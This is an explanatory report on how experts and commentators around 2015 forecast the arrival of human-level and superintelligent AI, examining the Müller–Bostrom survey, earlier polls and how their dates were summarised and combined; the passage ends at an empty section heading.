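# Forecasts of superintelligent AI around 2015: the dates given, who gave them, and how they have held up

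## What people were asked to predict in 2015

Around 2015, AI researchers, technology executives, writers and members of the public predicted when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive. Some expected it by about 2030, others towards the end of the century, and a minority thought it would never come. Many of the dates repeated in blogs and articles came from surveys of AI researchers, but the main question in those surveys was about a lesser milestone, a machine about as capable as an ordinary person. Comparing the forecasts therefore requires attention to definitions and a little arithmetic.

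### Human-level AI, AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

The AI programs of 2015 were narrow, meaning that each did one kind of task, such as recognising faces, searching the web or playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human-level ability across the board, though definitions differed in how much ability they required. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, defines AGI in its overview *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* as AI that "would outperform humans at nearly every cognitive task". AGI is also the name of a research community that tried to build general intelligence directly. Most AI researchers worked instead on specialised problems like playing Go or reading mammograms, as Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*.

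The looser phrase "human-level AI" is hard to apply because machines do not match people evenly. Computers had been superhuman at arithmetic for decades but were still poor at ordinary conversation. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in *A Difficult Topic* (2015) that the idea of a human level may not make much sense for some designs. His *Superintelligence* (2014) reports that some researchers declined to give any date for this reason.

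*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a questionnaire from 2012 and 2013 that used a newly coined term, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), because existing terms would have tied it to one camp or another. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom also conceded afterwards that "most professions" could mean either most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people do. A machine that could drive, clean, sell and keep accounts might be able to do the jobs of a large share of workers, but still be unable to do most of the occupations that exist.

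In 2016 a different team, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, used the same term but defined it more strictly. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they counted HLMI as achieved only when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They noted that earlier surveys with looser definitions should, other things being equal, give earlier dates. They also asked some respondents a similar question about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

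Superintelligence is a later milestone, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that goes far beyond human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz doesn't qualify, because it is only smart at chess. The definition leaves open how such an intellect might be built and whether it would be conscious. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a poll that used an older definition of Bostrom's, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly everything, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire asked about machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, which is arguably a lower bar, since few professions require general wisdom.

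The blog Wait But Why (2015) gave general readers a more extreme idea than any of these. It pictured intelligence as a staircase on which a machine only slightly above people would be as far beyond them as they are beyond chimpanzees. The superintelligence it described was far above anything on the staircase and would come from an intelligence explosion, the very rapid improvement that might follow once AI can do AI research itself.

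The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. Suppose that in 2035 a company switches on a machine that does most jobs, from keeping books to driving vans, about as well as the average employee. It cannot perform surgery, and for some work it costs more than a person would. This machine would count as HLMI under the 2012–2013 definition, and many people would call it AGI. It would not meet the 2016 definition, which requires machines to be both better and cheaper than people at every task. Nobody could call it superintelligent, because it does no job brilliantly. Three forecasters who agreed about the whole course of events could therefore answer 2035, 2050 and 2070, each naming the year in which a different definition is met, and all three could be right.

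Respondents in one poll gave different answers for human-level AI and superintelligence. The University of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry* (2015) reports an informal email poll of a little over 70 students, staff, alumni and associates. For AI that matches people in almost all key cognitive tasks, 30% chose 2050 or earlier and 7% answered "never". For superintelligence, 6% chose 2050 or earlier and 27% answered "never". The sample is too small and too local to show much about the field, but the same group answered both questions, so the gap comes from the definitions. It is also coherent to expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), thought AI research might hit a wall of complexity that left computers as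 smart as people but no smarter, though with faster access to knowledge.

Writers for a general audience sometimes confused superintelligence with human-level machine intelligence. Haas (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, wrote that Bostrom's polls predicted superintelligence by 2040 or 2050. In Amara's transcript of Bostrom's 2015 TED talk, which has the same title, Bostrom gives the date for human-level machine intelligence, which he explains as the ability to do almost any job at least as well as an adult human.

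### How to read the forecasts

In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level. A single year doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so survey designers often ask for three. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", then asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. For each, respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

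A hypothetical respondent who answers 2025, 2045 and 2090 thinks there is a 10% chance that HLMI will exist by 2025, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. She considers HLMI as likely to arrive after 2045 as before it, though the middle year is easy to misread as her predicted date. An arrival in 2032 or 2070 would not show she was wrong. Her years also assume that no war or collapse stops research. Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher, made a real forecast of this kind, giving 2030, 2050 and 2100 as his three years for HLMI.

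Surveys usually summarize their answers with the median, the answer of the respondent in the middle. If five people give 2030, 2040, 2050, 2090 and 2500 as their 50% years, the median is 2050. The mean, or ordinary average, is 2142, later than four of the five answers, because one person answered 2500. No early answer can offset that one, since nobody can forecast a date in the past. This is why the median 50% year in Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2040, was about four decades earlier than the mean.

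An answer of "never" is hard to include in either figure because it is not a year. Müller and Bostrom left such answers out of their averages. If a sixth person joins the invented group and answers "never", leaving that answer out keeps the median at 2050. Counting it as later than any year moves the median to 2070, halfway between 2050 and 2090. When few people answer "never", the choice between these methods makes little difference.

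An aggregate forecast uses more of what each person said. Grace and colleagues took three points from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve of probability against time through them, and then averaged the curves of all respondents. Here is the idea with three invented people and their chances that HLMI exists by a given year:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 70% | 85% | 95% |
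| Ben | 10% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Carl | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

Ann's 50% year is 2030, Ben's is 2050, and Carl's is after 2100, so the median is 2050. The aggregate forecast, which averages their probabilities at each date, reaches 50% only in 2070 because Carl's low figures pull it down. Both dates are correct summaries of the same three opinions.

### Why the question became public in 2014 and 2015

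Researchers had been polling one another about human-level AI since the early 1970s, with little notice from outside the field. Public attention grew partly because deep learning, a method that trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, had begun to produce results that ordinary people could see. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) describes researchers repeatedly surprised by new systems for vision and speech. AI could translate speech on the fly, learn games without any programming specific to them, and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Google, Facebook and IBM were investing heavily. The University of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence gave a more modest account of the science in its newsletter, describing steady progress with no grand theoretical breakthrough in 2014. It attributed the public attention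 to speech and image recognition in consumer products and to a run of company purchases by Google and Facebook.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. He surveys the ways people might build a superintelligence, argues that the result would probably be catastrophic unless they took great care, and looks for ways to keep it under control. Before then, Brundage notes in his review, the topic had mostly been confined to conference papers, wide-ranging edited collections and books by journalists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that had long worked on the control of smarter-than-human AI, describes the change in *An Astounding Year* (2015). By its count, fewer than five people in the world worked full-time on that problem when *Superintelligence* appeared. A year later, Elon Musk, Bill Gates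 and Sam Altman were citing the book. MIRI was hardly a neutral source, but the endorsements are on public record.

The warnings from famous people reached a much larger audience than the book. In October 2014 Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that with AI "we're summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in January 2015 that he was among those concerned. None of the three gave a year in these remarks. Gates came closest, as he expected machines to take over many jobs first and become intelligent enough to worry about "a few decades after that".

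Also in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research on how to gain the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. More than 6,000 people signed. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* found the letter remarkably even-handed and the headlines about it alarmist. Such coverage created a demand for dates and led directly to at least one poll, in which the Georgia institute surveyed its own people.

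Bostrom did not think superintelligence was near, though a reader of the headlines could easily have concluded that he did. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, he writes that an imminent breakthrough is "no part of the argument", and that nobody can predict the timing with any precision. He thought it "somewhat likely" that superintelligence would arrive this century. He also thought the experts in his own survey were too confident that HLMI would come by 2075. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) notes that he rarely makes concrete predictions.

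Bostrom's case for acting early rests on how long the safety work might take. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, made the same case in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He argued that making smarter-than-human AI safe will probably take several decades of research and coordination, so the work should begin even if HLMI is unlikely within twenty years. He added that he and Bostrom both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. Critics who answered Bostrom's book by pointing to the limits of current AI had therefore missed its point, as Brundage complained. The date still affects how urgent the problem looks beside others, however. The Future of Life Institute said that the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng put near-term problems first because he expected advanced AI later.

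### The range of dates

The forecasts examined here range from 2030, about fifteen years ahead, to the end of the century, and then to "never". A poll about AGI that Wait But Why reported in January 2015 offered answers covering the same range. In it, 42% of respondents expected AGI by 2030, another 25% by 2050, another 20% by 2100 and 10% after 2100, while 2% answered "never". GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, listed the fact that "HLMI predictions range over about a century" as one reason to doubt such forecasts.

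The discussion notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014) put informed people's estimates anywhere from a few decades to a thousand years. Survey medians were closer together. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists seven surveys in which the median year given for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050. Few people in the AGI poll answered "never", but when the question was about superintelligence, 27% of the Georgia respondents did, as did a quarter of the 80 people who answered the 2016 poll.

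## The 2012–2013 expert poll behind most of the quoted dates

Writers who reported in 2014 and 2015 that experts expected human-level AI by 2040 or 2050 usually relied on a questionnaire that Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Nick Bostrom sent out in 2012 and 2013. They thought earlier polls had reached too few people from too narrow a range, and they wanted figures for *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom was still writing. They approached 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. They said they aimed to "gauge the perception" among experts, and they warned readers not to treat the results as well-founded predictions.

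### Whom Müller and Bostrom asked

One group surveyed was the 88 participants in a conference on the Philosophy and Theory of AI (PT-AI), which Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Most of them did theoretical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. They received the questionnaire more than a year after the conference, and 43 answered. Some of those who did not answer had come only for a workshop on philosophy and the web.

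Another 111 people had attended two linked meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom organised one meeting and hosted the other, announced the poll there, and ran it about ten days later. Most of the participants did technical work, and they shared the belief that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. Of the 111, 72 replied, by far the highest response rate of any group polled.

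The other two groups had no such connection with the organisers. The Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN) had about 250 members, all published researchers. Müller and Bostrom could reach them only through a mailing list, and 26 replied. For the last group, TOP100, they took the 100 most-cited authors in AI from Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013 and replaced those who had died. These were senior researchers, older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States. Twenty-nine of the 100 replied.

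Everyone outside the Greek group received a personal link and up to two reminders. The letter to the TOP100 authors urged them to answer even if they thought the exercise futile. It also gave the full title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which may have put off people who considered the subject silly. People who belonged to more than one group answered once, but Müller and Bostrom counted the reply in each group, so the 170 replies came from slightly fewer than 170 people. Computer scientists sent 107 of the replies and philosophers 20.

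### The dates each group gave

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), hoping to make people think about what it would take. Cognitive science was chosen by 48% of respondents, artificial neural networks by 40%, faster hardware by 37% and large datasets by 36%. Groups differed most on whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain in software), which 46% of the AGI group and nobody in TOP100 chose. These preferences had no relevant correlation with the dates people gave.

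The next question asked for the 10%, 50% and 90% years for HLMI, meaning a machine able to do most professions as well as a typical human. The median answers were:

| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI (philosophy and theory) | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI (general intelligence) | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN (Greek researchers) | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
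| TOP100 (most-cited authors) | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The poll's best-known figure is its combined 50% year, 2040. It matches the AGI group's year rather than the 2048 or 2050 given by the other three groups because AGI participants made up 20% of the people invited but sent 42% of the replies. The Greek association received 46% of the invitations and sent 15% of the replies.

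An invented example shows how one group can pull the median this far. Suppose 46 of the 72 AGI respondents and 40 of the 98 other respondents gave 2040 or earlier. Most of the 98 then expected an even chance only after 2040. Yet 86 of all 170 respondents, just over half, gave 2040 or earlier, so the combined median cannot be later than 2040. Rounding probably helped as well. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), which reported an earlier poll, noted that respondents typically rounded to the decade. If many people answer exactly 2040, the median is 2040 whenever it falls among those answers.

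If each group counted equally, the median of the four 50% years would be 2049. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives a suitably loose date for the 50% chance, "around 2040-2050". Summaries such as *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* gave only 2040 and attributed it to AI researchers, though most of the PT-AI participants did no technical work in the field.

The paper gives 2024, 2050 and 2070 for TOP100, as does the results page on the conference's website, PT-AI. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* instead gives 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for all respondents, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. The same error appears in the reading group's notes and in AI Impacts' longer list of surveys. It puts the most eminent group's 50% year a decade too early and makes those researchers appear to agree with the AGI enthusiasts.

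Even with the correct figures, the groups differed less than their reputations would suggest. The philosophers and theorists, supposedly the sceptics, gave a 50% year two years earlier than the most-cited authors did. All four groups put the 10% year between 2020 and 2024. The 90% years varied more, from 2065 in the AGI group to 2093 among the Greek researchers.

The groups disagreed more about whether HLMI would be good for humanity in the long run. On average, AGI respondents gave a 24% chance to existential catastrophe, the worst outcome listed. The average was 18% in PT-AI, 8% in TOP100 and 6% in the Greek group. The average for all respondents, 18%, therefore depends on the mix of groups, as the year 2040 does.

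### Very late answers and "never"

Very late answers pulled the mean year given for a 50% chance to 2081, 41 years after the median. With about 163 people answering, a single answer of the year 3000 raises the mean by about six years, so a handful of such answers could produce the whole gap.

This affects small groups more. The mean 90% year among the Greek researchers was 2292, two centuries after their median. With only 26 people in the group, one or two answers near 5000, the latest year they could choose, could account for most of that gap. The medians don't show how widely the answers varied. The standard deviation was 153 years for the 50% year and 396 for the 90% year.

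The medians and means leave out the people who ticked "never": two (1.2%) for the 10% year, seven (4.1%) for the 50% year and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% year.

Ticking "never" at the 90% mark means only that the respondent doesn't put the chance of HLMI as high as 90%, however long the wait. Someone who ticks it but answers 2060 for the 50% year still thinks HLMI will probably exist one day. At least 21 of the 28 held a view of this kind, since only seven ticked "never" at the 50% mark.

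Leaving out seven answers makes little difference to the median 50% year. Counting them as later than any date would move the midpoint by only three or four places among more than 160 answers. Leaving out 28 answers has a larger effect on the 90% year. Its median of 2075 covers only the 142 people who named a year. Counting the other 28 as later than any date would move the median to the 60th percentile of those 142 answers. The median for the whole sample was therefore probably later than 2075, although the published tables don't show by how much.

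When asked about research approaches, about 30 people, or 17.8%, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. Unless many of the 30 skipped the question about dates, some of them must have read one of the two questions in an unexpected way or answered it carelessly.

### The people who did not reply

Almost seven in ten of the people invited did not answer. Müller and Bostrom worried that those who thought HLMI unlikely, or thought the idea confused, would be the least inclined to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, for example, a philosopher known for arguing that computers could not reproduce human intelligence, was invited because he had given a keynote talk at the Thessaloniki conference. He would probably have answered "never", but he refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. He said that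 discussing imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI".

To learn what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three replied. The two from TOP100 gave HLMI a 50% chance by a year 25 years earlier than their group's median, while the one from PT-AI gave a year 55 years later than that group's. Müller and Bostrom said three replies were too few for a confident judgement, but that they had found no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later.

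This is very little reassurance. The other 25 people still did not respond, and the three who did may well have been the least hostile of the 28. Müller and Bostrom pointed out that the one extra respondent from PT-AI, the more sceptical group, expected HLMI earlier than the group's mean. But a few very late answers had pushed that mean to 2092, and at least half the group also gave earlier dates. The new respondent's date was later than the group's median.

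Some people who did reply had doubts much like Dreyfus's. Their remarks are online in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, wrote that most of the questionnaire made sense only for people who believed HLMI was possible. Rolf Pfeifer, a roboticist, found it extremely hard to offer more than a guess. J. Mark Bishop suspected that the sample leaned towards optimism. He also thought that, under the definition of HLMI, even someone who expected machines to match people in tightly specified professions would have to answer "never". An anonymous respondent suggested instead that machines might already meet the definition, depending on how one counts professions and reads "most".

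Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had a non-technical reason for doubt. He could not see who would have an incentive to build a machine with broad powers to act on its own when one that advised people would be enough. Benjamin Kuipers thought unknown obstacles were the most important factor in judging the timing. He recalled the mathematician David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics, which looked plausible in 1900 and much less so by 1935.

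The few respondents who gave dates in their comments disagreed widely. Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories, who expected neuroscience to reveal the brain's remaining principles by 2019, predicted HLMI between 2017 and 2025. Marios Daoutis wrote of the next 50 to 100 years. Sam Freed commented that he wouldn't be in the field of human-like AI if he were not strongly optimistic about it, which is one reason polls of this kind may lean early.

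*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* makes a rough attempt to measure that lean by comparing public predictions made since 2000 by AGI researchers with those of other AI researchers. It finds that the AGI predictions resemble the more optimistic half of the rest, and estimates that choosing people from optimistic communities could bring a median forward by a few decades at most. Part of the difference might also come from knowledge, since people who work directly on general intelligence may understand its prospects better. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the gap between the AGI group and the others at the 50% mark was smaller, at eight to ten years.

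### The polls of 2006 to 2011

Müller and Bostrom worded their questions so that readers could compare the answers with those from earlier polls, the oldest of which was Donald Michie's, published in 1973. Polls from the years just before theirs had produced very different results, depending largely on who was polled.

The most sceptical answers came from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years since the summer project that gave the field its name. Müller took part, and he and Bostrom later obtained the unpublished results from the organisers. Participants were asked when machines would first be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who voted, 50 said it would take more than fifty years, 50 said it would never happen, and 23 expected it within fifty years.

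According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, Luke Muehlhauser pointed out that many of those voters may have been students, and he thought some might have taken the question to include consciousness. A second vote on the same day suggests that the wording mattered. This time the question was when people would understand the brain's mental steps well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, and 21% of the 89 voters answered "never", about half the earlier share.

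*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports much more hopeful answers from 21 participants at the 2009 AGI conference in Washington, 17 of whom were active AI researchers. The survey covered several milestones instead of a single "human level". The median year given for a 50% chance was 2030 for doing as well as a third-grade pupil (about age nine), 2040 for passing as a person in conversation (the Turing test), and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

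The participants did not agree on the order in which these would come. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine account of the same poll, quotes one who thought Nobel-level work would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide its superior abilities. The Turing test was ambiguous, and when participants asked about it, the organisers told them to think of an hour-long version, since a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery. When participants considered a scenario in which AGI research received $100 billion a year, most moved their dates by only a few years. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* judges the participants to be experts in their field but probably highly selected for optimism.

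In January 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom polled attendees at a conference on machine intelligence run by their own institute at Oxford, and 35 people replied, about 41% of those present. They asked when machines would be able to replace humans in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median year given for a 50% chance was 2050. The middle half of the answers fell between 2040 and 2080, and the latest was 3050.

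Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat these results with great caution. The respondents were self-selected, and some had come in groups whose members probably thought alike. Sandberg and Bostrom also asked them about the next month's televised *Jeopardy!* match between IBM's Watson computer and two human champions. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5% chance of winning, and it won.

Three of the polls before Müller and Bostrom's asked for the same three probabilities. The third, a series of interviews by Alexander Kruel, was the source of Nils Nilsson's forecast. AI Impacts lists its results with the others:

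| Poll | Replies | What the machine must do | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 | Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–2012 | 37 | Roughly match people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
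| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The most demanding definition goes with the latest dates, as one would expect. But the groups also differed, so the table cannot show how much of the difference in dates comes from the definitions and how much from the groups.

After the 2011 AGI conference, the writer James Barrat and Ben Goertzel ran a simpler poll, emailing participants two questions. Of the more than 200 people registered, 60 replied. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100. Respondents could define AGI however they liked, so people who gave the same answer may have meant different things by it. Wait But Why later presented this poll to its large readership.

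The agreement among these polls is weaker evidence than it appears. AI Impacts found seven surveys with estimates clustered between 2035 and 2050, but four of these are the separate groups in Müller and Bostrom's poll. The other three are by Baum and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom, and Kruel. Müller and Bostrom noted a significant overlap between attendees of the 2009 and 2011 meetings, and about half of Kruel's interviewees worked on AGI.

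Only the Greek and TOP100 groups consisted of AI researchers not selected for an interest in general intelligence or its philosophy. Together they sent 55 replies, and both groups gave 2050. A broader survey of the field came in 2016, when Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies.

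## How the date for superintelligence was reached from the date for human-level AI

Nearly all the surveys quoted around 2015 gave dates for human-level AI, so one participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* asked whether anyone had ever polled experts about superintelligence itself. Müller and Bostrom had asked experts when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, and then how soon superintelligence would follow. Anyone who wanted a single year for superintelligence had to combine the two answers.

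### The question about the next step

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They then asked how likely it was that, within two years and within thirty years of that point, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". For each period, respondents chose a probability from a menu in steps of 1%. The median answers were:

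| Group | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (general intelligence) | 15% | 90% |
| PT-AI (philosophy and theory) | 10% | 60% |
| EETN (Greek researchers) | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 (most-cited authors) | 5% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 75% |

Respondents gave these probabilities on the assumption that HLMI would exist, so the probabilities alone are not forecasts of superintelligence. Someone who thought HLMI would almost certainly never exist could still give a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of it.

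Few respondents expected a sudden leap. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked about a two-year step to machines vastly better than people at all tasks, and their median was also 10%. Opinions about a thirty-year step varied much more. The combined median of 75% is well above the figure for every group except the AGI participants, whose many replies pulled it up. The mean was 62%, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, which cannot go much above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some respondents must have thought the step nearly certain within thirty years, while others thought it unlikely.

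Summaries of the poll made the experts sound more confident than this. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect systems to move on to superintelligence "in less than 30 years". Muehlhauser, writing only about the most-cited researchers in an article for the World Economic Forum, reported that they expected superintelligence to follow HLMI within the next few decades. The median respondent in that group gave a 50% chance of this happening within thirty years, and so an equal chance that it would take longer or never happen.

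### Combining the two answers

Müller and Bostrom published no date for superintelligence. The dates in this section were calculated for this report from the medians in their survey, and no respondent gave these dates.

Superintelligence exists by some year T if HLMI arrives in an earlier year, h, and the next step then takes no longer than the time left, T minus h. The chance of this for a particular h is the chance that HLMI arrives in that year multiplied by the chance that the step is short enough. Adding up all the possible arrival years gives the total:

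P(superintelligence by T) = sum over h of P(HLMI arrives in h) × P(lag ≤ T − h)

The survey gives only a few points on each curve, and the simplest way to fill the gaps is with straight lines. For all respondents together, the chance that HLMI exists rises from zero in 2012 to 10% in 2022, 50% in 2040 and 90% in 2075. The chance that superintelligence has followed rises from zero when HLMI arrives to 10% after two years and 75% after thirty. Respondents gave no figure for longer lags, so the calculation keeps the chance at 75% after that.

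The chance of superintelligence by 2030 is found by taking each year in which HLMI could arrive, multiplying the chance that it arrives that year by the chance that superintelligence follows by 2030, and adding the results. Between 2022 and 2040, the chance that HLMI exists rises by 40 percentage points, so the chance that it arrives in 2025 is about 2.2%. The chance that superintelligence follows within the remaining five years is about 17%, so 2025 contributes 0.4%. An arrival in 2015 is less likely (1%) but leaves fifteen years, which raises the chance of superintelligence following in time to 40%, so it also contributes 0.4%. An arrival in 2029 contributes only 0.1%. The total for all years is about 6%, and more than half of that comes from the possibility that HLMI arrives by 2022.

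The same calculation for each group gives:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 8% | 37% | 81–90% | about 2058 |
| PT-AI | 4% | 19% | 53–57% | about 2090 |
| EETN | 4% | 17% | 45–46% | not by 2100 |
| TOP100 | 3% | 14% | 45–50% | not by 2100 |
| All | 6% | 29% | 67–74% | about 2069 |

The figures for 2100 are ranges because the last 10% of the probability for HLMI, beyond the 90% year, has no date. The lower figure applies if none of that 10% falls between the 90% year and 2100, and the higher figure applies if all of it falls immediately after the 90% year.

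The groups' 50% years for HLMI ranged only from 2040 to 2050, but the AGI group reached 50% for superintelligence more than thirty years before any other group. Most of this difference comes from the question about the lag between HLMI and superintelligence, which the press and blogs quoted much less often than the year 2040. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites the combined HLMI and lag medians as evidence of how likely superintelligence is this century. Together those medians imply a chance of roughly 70%, but the most-cited researchers' own answers imply no more than 50%.

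### How far to trust the combined dates

The result for the most-cited researchers depends heavily on how the lag curve is assumed to continue beyond thirty years after HLMI. If it stays at 50%, the chance of superintelligence can never exceed 50%, even if HLMI is certain. If it keeps rising at the same pace until it reaches 100%, about 61 years after HLMI, the group's 50% date falls in the late 2070s. The same change moves the date for all respondents much less, from 2069 to about 2063. Holding the curve level after thirty years gives the lowest chances that fit the respondents' answers about that point, so any error from this assumption makes the dates too late.

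Using the mean lag answers instead of the medians makes the combined date later. The mean chance of superintelligence was 19% within two years of human-level AI and 62% within thirty, which puts the 50% date for all respondents in the late 2070s. The chance by 2030 rises only from 6% to 7%. Nothing in the survey shows whether the mean or the median is better for this calculation.

The formula also uses the same lag curve for every arrival year, though the lag may depend on when HLMI arrives. If it arrives in 2070 rather than 2025, computers will probably be faster, which could shorten the lag. But HLMI might arrive late because intelligence is harder to build than people expected, and then the lag might be long too. Müller and Bostrom did not ask how the lag would depend on the date. They also told respondents to assume no major disruption to science when dating HLMI, but did not repeat this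 in the lag question.

Adding the two medians can also mislead because the median respondent on one question need not be the median respondent on the other. Suppose one person expects HLMI in 2030 and superintelligence ten years later, another expects 2040 and a lag of forty years, and a third expects 2080 and a lag of twenty. Their dates for superintelligence are 2040, 2080 and 2100, with a median of 2080. But the median date for HLMI is 2040 and the median lag is twenty years, which add up to 2060 rather than 2080. It would be better to combine each respondent's own answers first and then summarise the results. Müller and Bostrom put their raw data online, which made this possible, but readers with only the published medians could not do it.

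Even a correctly combined median would hide the disagreement among respondents. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an analysis of later surveys, shades the area covered by the middle half of the respondents' probability curves to show how widely experts differ. No such range is available for the dates above. They are best read as rough conversions of the survey answers into dates for superintelligence, which is what people were asking about, and are accurate to within a decade or two at best.

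### Tim Urban's estimate of 2060

In January 2015, many general readers saw the same figures combined differently on Tim Urban's blog, Wait But Why. Urban started from 2040, the 50% year for HLMI. He noted that the survey did not give the lag to superintelligence that the median participant would consider 50% likely, so he guessed twenty years for "ballpark purposes" and arrived at 2060.

The guess about the lag was a good one, since a straight line between the two survey points reaches 50% after about 19 years. Adding the two midpoints is less sound, because the two-step calculation gives only a 41% chance of superintelligence by 2060 for all respondents, and 22% for the most-cited researchers. The chance is below 50% because each step can be late by much more than it can be early. In the calculation, HLMI can arrive at most 28 years before its 2040 midpoint, but there is a 10% chance that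 it arrives more than 35 years after. The step from HLMI to superintelligence can be at most 19 years shorter than its midpoint, but there is a 25% chance that it takes more than 30 years or never happens.

Urban called the statistics speculative and said that they represented only the centre of expert opinion. He also wrote that a large portion of the people who knew most about the subject would agree that 2060 was a very reasonable estimate, although nobody had asked them about that date. Later in the post, he compared the inventor Ray Kurzweil's earlier dates with the survey and attributed "AGI by 2040, ASI by 2060" to its median respondent (ASI is his abbreviation for artificial superintelligence), although the lag between the two dates was his own guess.

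### Bostrom's later dates

Bostrom himself thought the survey's dates for HLMI were too early, or at least too confident. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* put up for discussion, he writes that the medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". The median respondent gave a 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist in 2075, which Bostrom considered too low even for 2100.

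He did not say what the figure should be, but if the chance that HLMI exists by 2075 were 75% instead of 90%, with everything else unchanged, the combined 50% date for superintelligence would move from 2069 to the late 2070s.

The reading group asked whether Bostrom should trust his own opinion over the combined judgement of many AI experts. He partly answers this in the book, warning that the surveys don't support strong conclusions because of small samples, selection biases and, above all, the unreliability of subjective opinions. Unreliability is a reason to spread the probability more widely, mostly towards later dates, and selection bias is probably another reason to favour later dates. Neither shows that 10% was wrong, and Bostrom's view was as subjective as those he was correcting.

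### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

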